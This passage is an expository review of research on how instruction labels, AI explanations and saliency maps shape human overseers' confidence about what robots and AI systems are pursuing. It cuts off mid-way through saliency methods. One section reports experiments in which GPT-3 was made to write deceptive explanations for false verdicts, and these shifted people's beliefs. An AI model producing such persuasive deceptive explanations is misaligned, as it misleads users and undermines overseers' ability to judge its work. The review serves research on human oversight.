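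Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) turned this suspicion into a method in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. They work on the reverse problem, in which a robot infers what a person wants. Their robot estimates both the person's goal and how closely the person's actions fit that goal. If the actions look almost random under every goal on the robot's list, the true goal is probably not on it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when a wrong goal happens to explain the actions well. The film of the salad dressing is such a case, because the caption explains the movement perfectly and the viewer has no reason to look for another explanation.

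Even observers who have thought of the alternative become overconfident if they overestimate how much undiagnostic behaviour reveals. They can easily notice that a film is what they would expect if the caption were true, but forget to ask whether they would expect the same film if it were false. Suppose an observer treats every ordinary success as doubling the odds that the policy uses language, when it really multiplies them by 1.07. After ten successes in a row, the observer is 99.9% sure that the policy uses language, but should be only 67% sure.

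A viewer may use a caption to interpret the behaviour and then treat that interpretation as further evidence for the caption, which counts the caption twice. For example, when an arm drifts towards a group of objects and the caption mentions the dressing, the viewer sees the arm reaching for the dressing and takes this as confirmation of the caption. Suppose captions like this one are right 80% of the time. A viewer who then sees three ambiguous movements should still be 80% confident. If they read each movement in the caption's favour and let it double the odds, they go from 4:1 to 32:1, or 97%, which is 17 percentage points too confident.

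*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) describes a model of "double updating", in which people interpret an ambiguous signal in light of what they already believe, then remember the interpretation and forget the ambiguity. In the paper's example, two people start with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 for the same claim. A clear signal in favour of the claim, of a type that is right two-thirds of the time, moves them to 6/7 and 2/5. The next signal is ambiguous and should move neither. The first person interprets it as support and rises to 12/13, while the second interprets it as opposition and falls back to 1/4.

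Fryer and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which more than 600 people read summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty. Participants with opposite extreme views differed by 0.8 standard deviations in how they rated the same summaries, and over half ended up further from the average opinion on at least one topic. Fryer and colleagues concede that these results do not rule out Bayesian reasoning, because rich enough background beliefs could justify almost any response. The participants also had political views to defend, and someone watching a robot arm usually does not.

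An older experiment looks closer to the case of a labelled film. In *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, Darley and Gross (1983) told some students that a schoolgirl came from a wealthy background and others that she came from a poor one. Students who knew only her background rated her ability at about her grade level in both cases. Students who also watched her give mixed answers in a test rated the "wealthy" girl above her grade and the "poor" girl below it, and both groups cited the test as their evidence. However, the economics site Econlib quotes an article in which Claire Lehmann writes that two attempts at exact replication found the opposite pattern. The study is therefore weak evidence that people double count, although it illustrates the error well.

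### When relying on the label is reasonable

Trusting a label can also be sensible. Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a friend who reports seeing a coyote near her house in Berkeley. Coyotes live in the hills nearby, so one believes her. If she reported a polar bear, one would assume she was mistaken. Anyone with ordinary knowledge of the area should treat the two reports differently, even though doing so looks like confirmation bias. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) similarly argues that someone with a strong prior is right to be slow to abandon it. If robots usually do what their operators ask, a viewer who believes the caption is using a good prior, and demanding a test for every film would waste effort.

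This is right, and Ying and colleagues' participants would have done worse had they ignored the instructions. But it justifies only a high starting probability that the agent is pursuing the instructed goal. It does not justify raising that probability after watching behaviour that would have looked the same whether or not the agent was pursuing that goal.

The label also has to be a reliable guide to what the policy pursues. A caption nearly always accurately records what the operator asked for, but how often the policy pursues that outcome can change with the scene, as it did for OpenVLA-OFT. A viewer who had learned from LIBERO's Goal suite that this policy depends on its instructions would be wrong to expect the same in the Object suite.

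The observer must also keep some probability on the alternative and update that probability when diagnostic evidence appears. General scepticism is not enough, because a sceptical observer can still interpret evidence selectively. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) sets out conditions under which people who only partly trust a source read mixed evidence as support for what they already believed. An observer might likewise dismiss a failed swap as a glitch but accept every ordinary success at face value.

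These conditions are hardest to meet in the cases where overseers most need them. People learn which friends to trust because they eventually find out which reports were false, but overseers may not find out that an instruction label is false. This is because, in familiar scenes, a policy that ignores the instruction may succeed about as often as one that follows it.

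## How a stated goal changes what people see in behaviour

A viewer can count a caption as evidence twice only if the caption changes how the viewer sees or remembers a movement. Psychologists have tested for this change with films of human hands.

In *Observers translate information about other agents' higher-order goals...*, McDonough, Parrotta and colleagues (2025) showed participants an overhead view of a hand at the bottom of the screen and two objects at the top, such as a banana and a hammer. A voice said something like "I'm really hungry!", which fitted one object without naming it. The hand then moved towards the left object, the right object or the space between them, and vanished after 250 to 400 milliseconds. Participants clicked where they had last seen the tip of its index finger. The hand moved in the same ways whichever object the statement fitted, so a consistent difference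 in the clicks would have to come from the statement.

The researchers ran three experiments with 54 people in each, and recorded their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance.

| Statement | Participants' task before the movement | Shift in clicks |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm really hungry!" | Work out which object the person wants | 3.56 pixels |
| "I'm really hungry!" | Just listen | 1.44 pixels |
| "I'm really not hungry!" | Work out which object the person does not want | −0.46 pixels |

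The shift is the difference in average horizontal click position between when the statement referred to the object on the right and when it referred to the object on the left. A positive shift means that clicks moved towards the object the statement referred to. The shift of −0.46 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The third experiment tests the most obvious alternative explanation, that the words simply draw attention to the banana. "I'm really not hungry" also draws attention to the banana, and participants had to pick it out before the hand moved, yet their clicks did not shift. If participants in the first two experiments had been attending to the relevant object's side, they should have been more precise when the hand moved towards that object, but they were not. Few participants guessed the hypothesis, and those who came closest did not show larger shifts.

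The result for people who just listened is less secure, because it was borderline significant (p = 0.050) and was not significant when McDonough and colleagues tested whether it would generalise to other statements. They suggest that turning "I'm hungry" into an expectation about a movement takes some effort. In earlier studies where the words specified the action directly, the effect was about as large whether or not people had to think about the words. Robot instructions usually name the object and the action, so a caption may have this effect even if the viewer doesn't think hard about it.

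### How large the shift is

A shift of 3.56 pixels is less than 0.2% of the width of the researchers' standardised 1,920-pixel screen. One person's clicks typically varied by about 28 pixels from trial to trial, and participants clicked an average of 6 pixels too far to the right whatever they had heard. A shift this small could change someone's judgement about a goal only when the movement was almost evenly balanced between two objects.

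The previous section's example of double counting assumed that a viewer let each ambiguous movement double the odds in favour of the caption. These experiments suggest a smaller effect. Suppose that, when the hand vanishes, its expected positions under the two goals are D pixels apart, and that viewers judge position with a normally distributed error of σ pixels. If a statement moves the remembered hand by δ pixels, and the viewer treats that memory as fresh evidence, the odds change by a factor of

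exp(D × δ / σ²)

Half the gap in the first experiment gives δ = 1.8, and the spread of the clicks gives σ = 28. If D is 100, a figure chosen for illustration, the factor is about 1.26. Three such movements would raise a viewer's confidence in the caption from 80% to 89%, compared with 97% in the earlier example. The viewer would still be overconfident by 9 percentage points, instead of 17, because the movements supported neither goal.

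Even this assumes that viewers then use the shifted memory as evidence. McDonough and colleagues did not ask participants what the hand was trying to reach or how sure they were. They also included no neutral statement, so the experiments show that two different statements lead people to give different reports, but not how far either statement shifts those reports from what people would have said without it.

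The researchers expected the statements to matter most when the hand headed between the objects, because its target was then unclear. The shift was larger for those movements, 3.29 pixels against 2.10, but the difference could be due to chance. Among people who just listened, only the ambiguous movements produced a reliable shift. McDonough and colleagues call this pattern tentative. If it holds up, a caption should influence people most when the goal is hardest to tell from the behaviour.

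People in these experiments report the hand's position from memory, after it has vanished. The shift could arise in vision, in short-term memory or in the decision about where to click, and McDonough and colleagues do not settle which for the kind of statement they used. The answer makes little practical difference to an overseer, who has to judge the robot from the same kind of report.

### Statements of intent, and orders

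Hudson, Nicholson and colleagues (2016), in *I see what you say*, used more direct statements. An actor said "I'll take it" or "I'll leave it", and his hand then reached towards an object or drew back from it before vanishing. A quarter of a second later, participants saw a still image of the hand and pressed a key if it was not where they had last seen it.

People find this harder when the image shows the hand slightly further along its path than when it shows it slightly further back, as if they remembered the hand travelling further than it did. Psychologists call this representational momentum, and it also occurs with moving objects. Hudson and colleagues found that the effect was stronger when the action matched the actor's statement. In their second experiment, the actor was as likely to reach after "I'll leave it" as after "I'll take it", and participants could do the task without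 listening to him, but his words still influenced their judgements. The samples were small, with 24 and 25 people after exclusions, although the results also held with everyone included.

An operator usually gives a robot its instruction and then watches what it does. A companion study, *One Step Ahead* (Hudson, Nicholson and colleagues, 2015), came closer to that situation by having participants give the orders themselves. In one version, they said "Take it" if the object was safe to touch, such as a wine glass, and "Leave it" if it was unsafe, such as a cactus. The hand then reached or withdrew regardless of what they had said.

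Representational momentum was again stronger when the action matched the order, by 1 to 9 percentage points for reaches and 3 to 14 for withdrawals (95% confidence intervals, 86 people). There was no such difference when participants named the object, called it "safe" or "painful", or pushed a joystick forwards or backwards. The words apparently had to specify what the other person was supposed to do, as an instruction to a robot does.

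### When the speaker is unreliable

Observers should give less weight to the statements of someone who often does the opposite of what he says. Hudson, Bach and Nicholson (2018), in *You Said You Would!*, tested whether people do. In their first experiment, the actor did what he said he would in 75% of trials for one group and 25% for another, and the researchers told each group what to expect. The statements influenced the first group's judgements but had no reliable effect on the second's.

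The researchers then tested separately the effects of what people saw and what they were told. One new group watched the reliable actor and another watched the unreliable one, but the researchers told both groups that his words and actions were unrelated. His statements now influenced both groups about equally, even though one group saw him contradict himself in three trials out of four. In the next experiment, both groups saw the actor keep his word half the time, but the researchers told one group that he usually did as he said and the other that he usually did the opposite. Again the groups did not differ reliably.

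People adjusted only when they had both heard that the actor was unreliable and seen it for themselves. In a final experiment, 34 people touched the screen where they had last seen the hand. The actor's statements shifted their answers by 4.5 to 8.5 pixels when he was reliable and by 0.5 to 4.1 pixels when he was not (95% confidence intervals). Their answers never shifted in the opposite direction, even when the actor usually did the opposite of what he said.

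An overseer might therefore watch a robot ignore several instructions and still let the caption influence how they see its next movement. A written warning that the robot often ignores instructions might not prevent this either. But Hudson and colleagues' participants had no reason to keep track of the actor's reliability, whereas an overseer does. The researchers suggest that, in everyday life, mistakes with serious consequences may prompt people to revise such expectations.

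When people usually do what they say they will, a stated goal can help an observer interpret an unclear glimpse of their behaviour more accurately. The statement's influence is therefore not an error in itself, and it leads to overconfidence only if the observer then counts the statement and the glimpse as separate evidence.

### People who act on someone else's instructions

Observers may also infer a person's attitudes from behaviour that someone else requested. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, asked participants to estimate the true attitude of someone whose speech or essay on a controversial topic they had just heard or read. In the experiment described in Carleton College's *Jones & Harris (1967)*, 51 psychology students at Duke University each read an essay for or against Fidel Castro, the leader of Cuba. The researchers told some students that the writer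 had chosen the side, and others that the course instructor had assigned it.

Readers of a pro-Castro essay judged its writer to be relatively favourable to Castro even when they knew the writer had been assigned that position (*Attributions*, a Macmillan textbook figure on the experiment). They did take some account of the assignment. Jones and Harris had predicted that the assignment would matter more when few people would be expected to hold the view, and all three of their experiments supported this to varying degrees.

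The correspondence bias is the tendency to infer attitudes or traits that match someone's behaviour. According to Carleton College's *Possible Explanations*, researchers have found this bias repeatedly for more than 30 years, including with different attitudes.

In *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, Edwards and Edwards (2022) repeated the experiment with an artificial agent. Each of 231 American participants watched a one-minute speech for or against legalising medical marijuana. The speaker was either a person or Pepper, a humanoid robot that gave the same speeches with similar gestures. The researchers told participants that the speaker had either chosen the position or been assigned it. Participants then rated what the speaker "truly believes" from 1 (opposes legalisation) to 7 (supports it).

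| Speaker and position | Speech in favour | Speech against | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, chosen | 5.72 | 3.81 | 1.91 |
| Person, assigned | 5.31 | 4.00 | 1.31 |
| Robot, chosen | 5.91 | 2.62 | 3.29 |
| Robot, assigned | 5.63 | 2.48 | 3.15 |

The differences in the "assigned" rows were well above zero for both speakers, and more than twice as large for the robot as for the person. They would have been near zero if participants had thought that an assigned speech revealed nothing about the speaker. Telling participants that the position was assigned reduced the difference by 0.60 for the person and 0.14 for the robot, but neither reduction is reliable because the overall effect of assignment was not statistically significant.

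Participants were also more confident about the robot's beliefs than about the person's, with average ratings of 4.95 and 4.42 out of 7. Whether the position was chosen or assigned made no reliable difference to their confidence. They had noticed this information, though, because they formed a better impression of the robot that argued against legalisation when someone had assigned it that position (4.7 out of 7) than when it had chosen the position itself (3.9).

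### Whether this is an error

One objection is that observers may have other good evidence about what the speaker believes. Edwards and Edwards cite a survey in which 91% of Americans favoured legalising marijuana for medical use, so a viewer can reasonably guess that someone assigned to speak in favour of it does favour it. But it would be just as reasonable to guess that someone assigned to speak against it favours it too. Participants instead rated the speaker who argued against it at 4.00, the midpoint of the scale, so the speech evidently influenced them.

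The midpoint is hard to interpret. Someone who thinks the speaker is undecided will choose it, but so may someone who thinks there is no way to tell. Such a scale can make people appear to hold an opinion on a question they would have preferred not to answer.

Edwards and Edwards also point out that nobody knows what an assigned speaker really believes, so no single answer can be called wrong. This is less of a problem when comparing speeches. If the organiser alone decided which side each speaker took, speakers on the two sides should have the same beliefs on average, and viewers have no reason to rate them differently. However, viewers might doubt that the organiser alone decided, and suspect that someone with strong objections would have refused.

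Robots are usually understood to have no private beliefs that could differ from what they say. Edwards and Edwards suggest that participants may have treated the robot's programming and its attitude as the same thing. If so, "it opposes legalisation" means only that the machine argues against legalisation, and the stronger result for the robot might reflect a different idea of what a belief is rather than worse reasoning.

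Saying that a robot "wants" to fetch the dressing is not always harmless, even if the speaker does not mean that the robot has an inner wish. The speaker may expect it to fetch the dressing again when the bottle is somewhere else. That expectation is about the robot's goal, and a test can show it to be wrong.

### What carries over to an instructed robot

A student who has to defend Castro will write a defence of him whether or not they admire him. Similarly, a robot arm in a scene with only one familiar task may fetch the dressing whether or not its policy uses the instruction. Observers can't tell from the behaviour whether the student admires Castro or whether the policy uses the instruction, but the essay experiments show that people may draw conclusions from such behaviour anyway.

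However, readers of the essay give too little weight to an instruction that correctly explains it, while the worry about the robot is that viewers give too much weight to an instruction that may be the wrong explanation. Taken literally, the correspondence bias predicts that people will overlook the operator's request and look for a cause inside the robot, so it does not predict that they will believe the caption.

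Jones and Harris told readers why the essay took the side it did, but readers still inferred an attitude from it. Someone watching a captioned robot usually has to think of the rival explanation unaided, and that explanation is less familiar, such as a movement memorised for that scene. Viewers might therefore neglect it even more often, but these experiments did not test that.

People may also see purpose in a robot's mistakes. In a doctoral dissertation, Zerka (2023) found that people read intention into ambiguous accidental behaviour by robots at least as readily as by humans. A viewer could likewise think that a robot arm closing on empty space had reached for something and missed.

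### The missing test on artificial agents

In the best test of instruction labels, researchers would establish what goal a robot pursued, then show people the same clip of it with a true instruction, a false one or none. None of the experiments described here does this. The experiments with hands paired the same movements with matching and mismatching statements, but the agents were human and the researchers measured remembered position. Edwards and Edwards used a robot and asked about confidence, but they varied only whether it had supposedly chosen its position, and they had no correct answer to compare with the ratings. Ying and colleagues knew the correct goal, but every instruction they showed was true. Darley and Gross showed one film under two descriptions, but its subject was a schoolgirl, and their result is in doubt.

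The claim that instruction labels make observers overconfident about artificial agents therefore rests on indirect evidence. That evidence gives reason to expect an effect, but not a large one, and more reason to expect it in some films than in others. The caption "cup" is unlikely to mislead viewers who clearly see the arm pick up a hammer. It is more likely to mislead them when the arm picks up the cup for a reason unrelated to the caption.

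## Why explanations raise trust even when they are inaccurate

Viewers can take an instruction label as an explanation of a robot's movement. For example, they may think the arm picked up the cup because someone asked it to. They may find this explanation convincing even if it is wrong. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied how people respond to explanations of different quality, including some that explain nothing.

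### Reasons with no content

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, called a reason without content "placebic", after the placebo. In a university library in New York, an experimenter approached 120 people about to use the copying machine and asked to go first. Some heard no reason, some heard "because I'm in a rush", and some heard the placebic reason "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone using a copying machine. The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

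| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

For small favours, the placebic reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues inferred that people often follow a script of agreeing to requests that come with a reason. On this view, they attend to the content of the reason only when agreeing would take some effort.

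The famous finding rests on a difference of five people. According to *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, the placebic reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points more for small favours than for large ones, with a standard error of 19 points, so the estimate is weak evidence that the size of the favour matters. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis.

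Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, used the same procedure with other reasons. People agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick", so they must have paid attention to the reason. Two of her studies, with 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce the original result, though she did not repeat the original conditions exactly. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the popular one that almost any reason will do.

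Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested placebic explanations in a mock nutrition app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother. One group saw no explanations, and another saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". A third group saw real explanations, which said the app would use the details to calculate calories and nutrients. Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw placebic explanations and all ten who saw real ones.

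For lunch, the app recommended a salad, although the mother disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. The groups were too small to support firm conclusions, and the placebic explanation had some content. People read that they would get the best result from the recommendation because the algorithm had calculated it. That is a poor reason, but it includes a promise of the best result, which the four people who chose the salad after reading it said they wanted. They may have responded more to this promise than to the form of the explanation.

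### Rated trust, acceptance and discrimination

The questionnaire in the nutrition study measured rated trust, which is how much people say they trust a system. The choice of lunch measured acceptance, which is how often people go along with the system's output. Neither could show whether people trusted the app when they should have, because there was no correct lunch. To find that out, researchers need a system whose answers are known to be right or wrong, and a measure of discrimination:

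discrimination = P(accept | system right) − P(accept | system wrong)

Someone who accepts everything scores zero, and so does someone who rejects everything.

Suppose people accept 60% of a system's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones without explanations, and 75% and 55% with them. Explanations raise both acceptance rates by 15 percentage points, but the gap between the rates stays at 20 points. If half the system's answers are right, people judge 60% of all its answers correctly with or without explanations. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises slightly, from 40% to 42%.

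The same explanations would look useful if the system were usually right. If 90% of its answers were right, the share people judge correctly would rise from 60% to 72%, because people would accept more answers and most of those would be right. If only 10% were right, the share would fall from 60% to 48%. An experiment with a very accurate system can therefore make explanations seem to help people tell right answers from wrong ones when they only lead people to accept more answers.

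Higher acceptance also does not by itself show overconfidence. A person who thinks an answer has a 55% chance of being right will accept it, and so will a person who is certain of it.

### Explanations written by language models

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers. The researchers wanted participants who could follow an explanation but could not solve the problem themselves. They made half of the answers wrong so that accepting every answer would give no advantage. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

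The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only R1's answers. Each of the others also saw either the reasoning trace, a summary of it, a one-sided argument that the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against the answer. A different language model wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations after R1 had answered.

| Explanation | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Discrimination (points) |
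|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Two-sided argument | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people told right answers from wrong ones better with every kind of explanation than with none, and as well with the reasoning trace as with the two-sided argument. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by less than 4 points. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

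The improvement may also be due to chance. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements. Assuming these are independent, the 15-point difference in discrimination between the reasoning trace and no explanation has a standard error of about 10 points. The study doesn't establish whether any of the explanations helped.

The participants' ratings are more worrying, because people most often felt they understood the AI's process when they read the text that had least to do with it. After each problem, they said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 57% of the reasoning traces. A trace may not faithfully record what R1 computed, but R1 did produce it on the way to the answer. Another model generated the one-sided argument to support an answer that already existed.

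When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time. The published rates imply that about 55% of the answers with traces they found helpful were right, compared with about 44% of those with traces they found unhelpful. Finding a trace helpful should therefore have raised the odds that the answer was right by a factor of only about 1.2. A language model can write a convincing case for a wrong answer almost as easily as for a right one, so a convincing case is weak evidence that the answer is right. Accepting an answer with a helpful trace was still more likely to be correct than rejecting it, but anyone who felt sure of the answer was overconfident.

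Other recent experiments give more support to the pessimistic view. Palod and colleagues cite one by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They also cite Steyvers and colleagues, who found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models when they read the models' default explanations. The second result is closer to overconfidence because it concerns what people believed about the models' accuracy, not only whether they accepted the answers.

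### Deliberately deceptive explanations

In the preprint *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 argue for conclusions they knew to be false. The 1,192 participants rated either news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read an AI verdict on each, and could then change their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, such as "This is true", while others also saw an explanation. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), reports on the 589 participants who rated headlines and gives the same main estimates.

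A wrong verdict on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation shifted belief a further 0.32 and 0.72 points in the same directions, less than half the effect of the verdict alone.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Both papers take their titles from this result. The researchers had not planned the comparison, and the difference may have arisen because people who already lean towards the truth have little room to move further towards it. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can go up by only one point after an honest explanation, but can go down by three after a deceptive one. The researchers instead suggest that deceptive explanations may persuade people through novelty and emotional content, as fake news does.

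Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines slightly more among participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about the headline than among other participants.

### Earlier experiments on confidence and fidelity

Many earlier studies used simpler systems and explained their output by marking the parts of the input that mattered most, for example with bar charts, highlighted words or, for images, saliency maps. With these systems, researchers can more easily check an explanation's fidelity, or how accurately it describes the process that produced the output.

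In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then let them switch to a model's prediction. People who saw the model's confidence score switched more often when the score was high, so their trust followed the model's reliability. Other people saw a chart of how much each attribute, such as age or occupation, contributed to the prediction. They switched about equally often whether the model was confident or not, as did people who saw neither chart nor score. The researchers had thought that a chart with no strong contributions might warn people about a doubtful prediction. Only nine people saw the charts, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

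Zhang and colleagues also reconsidered an experiment by Lai and Tan, in which explanations had helped people detect deception. The model was right 87% of the time, compared with 51% for people working alone. The explanations made people more willing to accept the model's output whether it was right or wrong. Their decisions improved because the model was usually right, as in the invented example with a 90% accurate system.

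The best evidence that not every explanation raises trust comes from Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*. They recruited 327 people, 286 of whom gave valid responses, to judge whether tweets were offensive. Each person judged 15 tweets alone, then judged them again while seeing the verdicts of a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The verdicts came with no explanation, with the four words that most influenced the classifier highlighted, or with four random words highlighted.

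To check fidelity, the researchers fed the classifiers only the highlighted words. The classifiers reached their original verdicts at least 97% of the time with the influential words and about 75% of the time with the random words, so even the random explanations carried some information. The table shows how much participants said they trusted each system.

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Influential words | Random words |
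|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust most. Explanations never raised rated trust, and random words given as explanations lowered it for the classifier with 76% accuracy. These results contradict the ratings from the nutrition app and come from a larger study, with about 32 people per condition instead of ten. Participants in this study could compare every verdict with their own reading of the tweet, whereas users of the nutrition app couldn't tell whether its recommendations were good.

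The participants' behaviour was less reassuring. Papenmeier and colleagues counted how often people changed their own judgement to match the 97% accurate classifier. When the person had been right and the classifier was wrong, people switched 36% of the time if they saw influential words, 17% if they saw random words and 6% if they saw no explanation. When the person had been wrong and the classifier was right, they switched 32%, 19% and 26% of the time, respectively. Discrimination, the rate of switching to right answers minus the rate of switching to wrong ones, was therefore −4 points with influential words, 2 with random words and 20 with no explanation. For the 76% accurate classifier, discrimination was 15, 6 and 22 points.

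These numbers are noisy because the better classifier usually made only one mistake in 15 tweets, and the researchers say the measure needs validation. Still, people who saw the faithful explanation rated the classifier lower than people who saw no explanation, but agreed with its wrong verdicts more often. A faithful explanation of a wrong verdict shows what led the system to it, and a reader may think those reasons were good.

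Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022), in *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, proposed a finer measure of how much people accept AI advice. They asked 167 people to predict students' grades and recorded how far each prediction moved after the person saw a model's advice. The advice significantly reduced people's errors only when the model was good, which is further evidence that the quality of the system matters. A large shift towards the advice shows only that the person accepted it, so researchers still have to check separately whether the advice was right.

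### When people notice a bad explanation

Random highlighting lowered people's trust when the classifier also made three or four mistakes in 15 tweets. Faulty logic can have a similar effect. Danry and colleagues found that people believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation did not support the verdict. In a study by Palod and colleagues, when participants found a reasoning trace unhelpful, they rejected most of the answers and judged 67% of them correctly.

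In each case, people could see something wrong with the explanation, such as an irrelevant word or a conclusion that did not follow. They were judging whether the explanation was plausible, and a plausible explanation can still have low fidelity. Conversely, *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. If a system relies on features that people would never use, a faithful explanation will look bad and an invented one may look better.

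Papenmeier and colleagues left open whether people would accept an explanation that looks meaningful but is unfaithful. The high ratings for one-sided arguments in the 2026 study suggest that they would accept one, at least as an account of how the AI reached its answer.

People do better when they can check the answer. In the same study, participants who said they already knew the answer to a problem judged the AI correctly 80% of the time without any explanation. Those who said they could not solve the problem did so 47% of the time, about as often as by guessing. An overseer watching a film of a robot can see whether it put the bottle in the basket, but the film contains no answer against which to check a claim about the robot's goal.

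### From trust in answers to judgements about goals

These experiments measured whether people trusted a system's answers or recommendations. Participants did not have to judge what an agent was trying to do, so the results apply to instruction labels only by analogy.

An explanation of an exam answer can contain a visible mistake, which may be why people who read R1's reasoning were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An instruction label gives no such clue, because the same words appear under the film whether or not the policy uses them.

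A label is closer in form to the bare verdicts that Danry and colleagues showed than to an argument. Those verdicts changed beliefs considerably without giving reasons, so a label could probably persuade people without an explanation. But the verdicts were judgments about what was true, while a label only records a request, and some viewers may not take it as a claim about the robot at all.

Given these experiments, if viewers say they trust a robot more or understand it better after a film is labelled with its instruction, that is not evidence that they have become better at judging its goal. To test whether they have, researchers would need to compare how often viewers accept the instructed goal when the policy pursues it with how often they accept it when the policy does not. The existing results are too mixed to predict the size of any effect, or to show that labels make viewers overconfident.

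## How saliency maps of agents are made and what viewers learn from them

A saliency map is a heat map that marks the parts of an agent's input that most affect its output when changed. Researchers compute it from the policy itself, so it seems to offer information that an instruction label cannot. Someone who suspects that a robot isn't tracking the salad dressing could check whether the map highlights the bottle.

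Researchers developed many of these maps for agents that play old Atari video games. In Breakout, one of these games, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and scores by knocking bricks out. A map can describe the agent's policy or its estimates of future reward. The state value V(s) estimates how much reward the agent will collect from the current screen s onward. The action value Q(s, a) estimates the same thing, assuming the agent takes action a first.

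### Four methods

Jacobian saliency measures how quickly an output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, write it for the action value as

wᵢ = ∂Q(s, a)/∂sᵢ

where sᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. The calculation is fast, but it describes only tiny changes, and these may correspond to nothing that could happen in the game. The maps are often scattered and hard to read.

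Perturbation saliency makes a larger change and measures the result. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small patch of the screen:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

I is the original image, A is a blurred copy, and M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen point and fades out around it. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so I′ is blurred near that point and sharp elsewhere. The researchers run the network on both images and compare the outputs:

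S_policy = ½ Σₐ (π(a | I) − π(a | I′))²
S_value = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

In the first formula, π is the network's raw score for each action, before it converts the scores to probabilities. The agent sees an 80-by-80-pixel screen. The researchers blur around every fifth pixel in each direction, so one map takes about 256 blurred images. They colour the policy map blue and the value map red.

Object saliency removes whole objects. Iyer and colleagues find each object by matching a stored picture of it against the screen, paint over it in the background colour, and calculate

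w = Q(s, a) − Q(s₀, a)

where s₀ is the screen without the object. A positive w means that the agent expects less reward when the object is missing, as it might for a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man. A ghost would usually have a negative w.

The fourth method, SARFA, tries to pick out what matters to the chosen action. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, illustrate the need for it with a chess position. Removing White's queen makes every move worse by about the same amount, so the older methods mark the queen even though it has nothing to do with the move the program chose. SARFA first converts the action values into relative preferences:

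P(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

It then calculates Δp, the fall in P for the chosen action when a feature is removed. It also calculates D, a measure of how much the preferences among the other actions change (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and sets K = 1/(1 + D). The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

This is low if either Δp or K is low. Suppose an agent can go left, stay or go right, with action values of 2, 1 and 0, and therefore goes left. Removing three different objects might have these effects:

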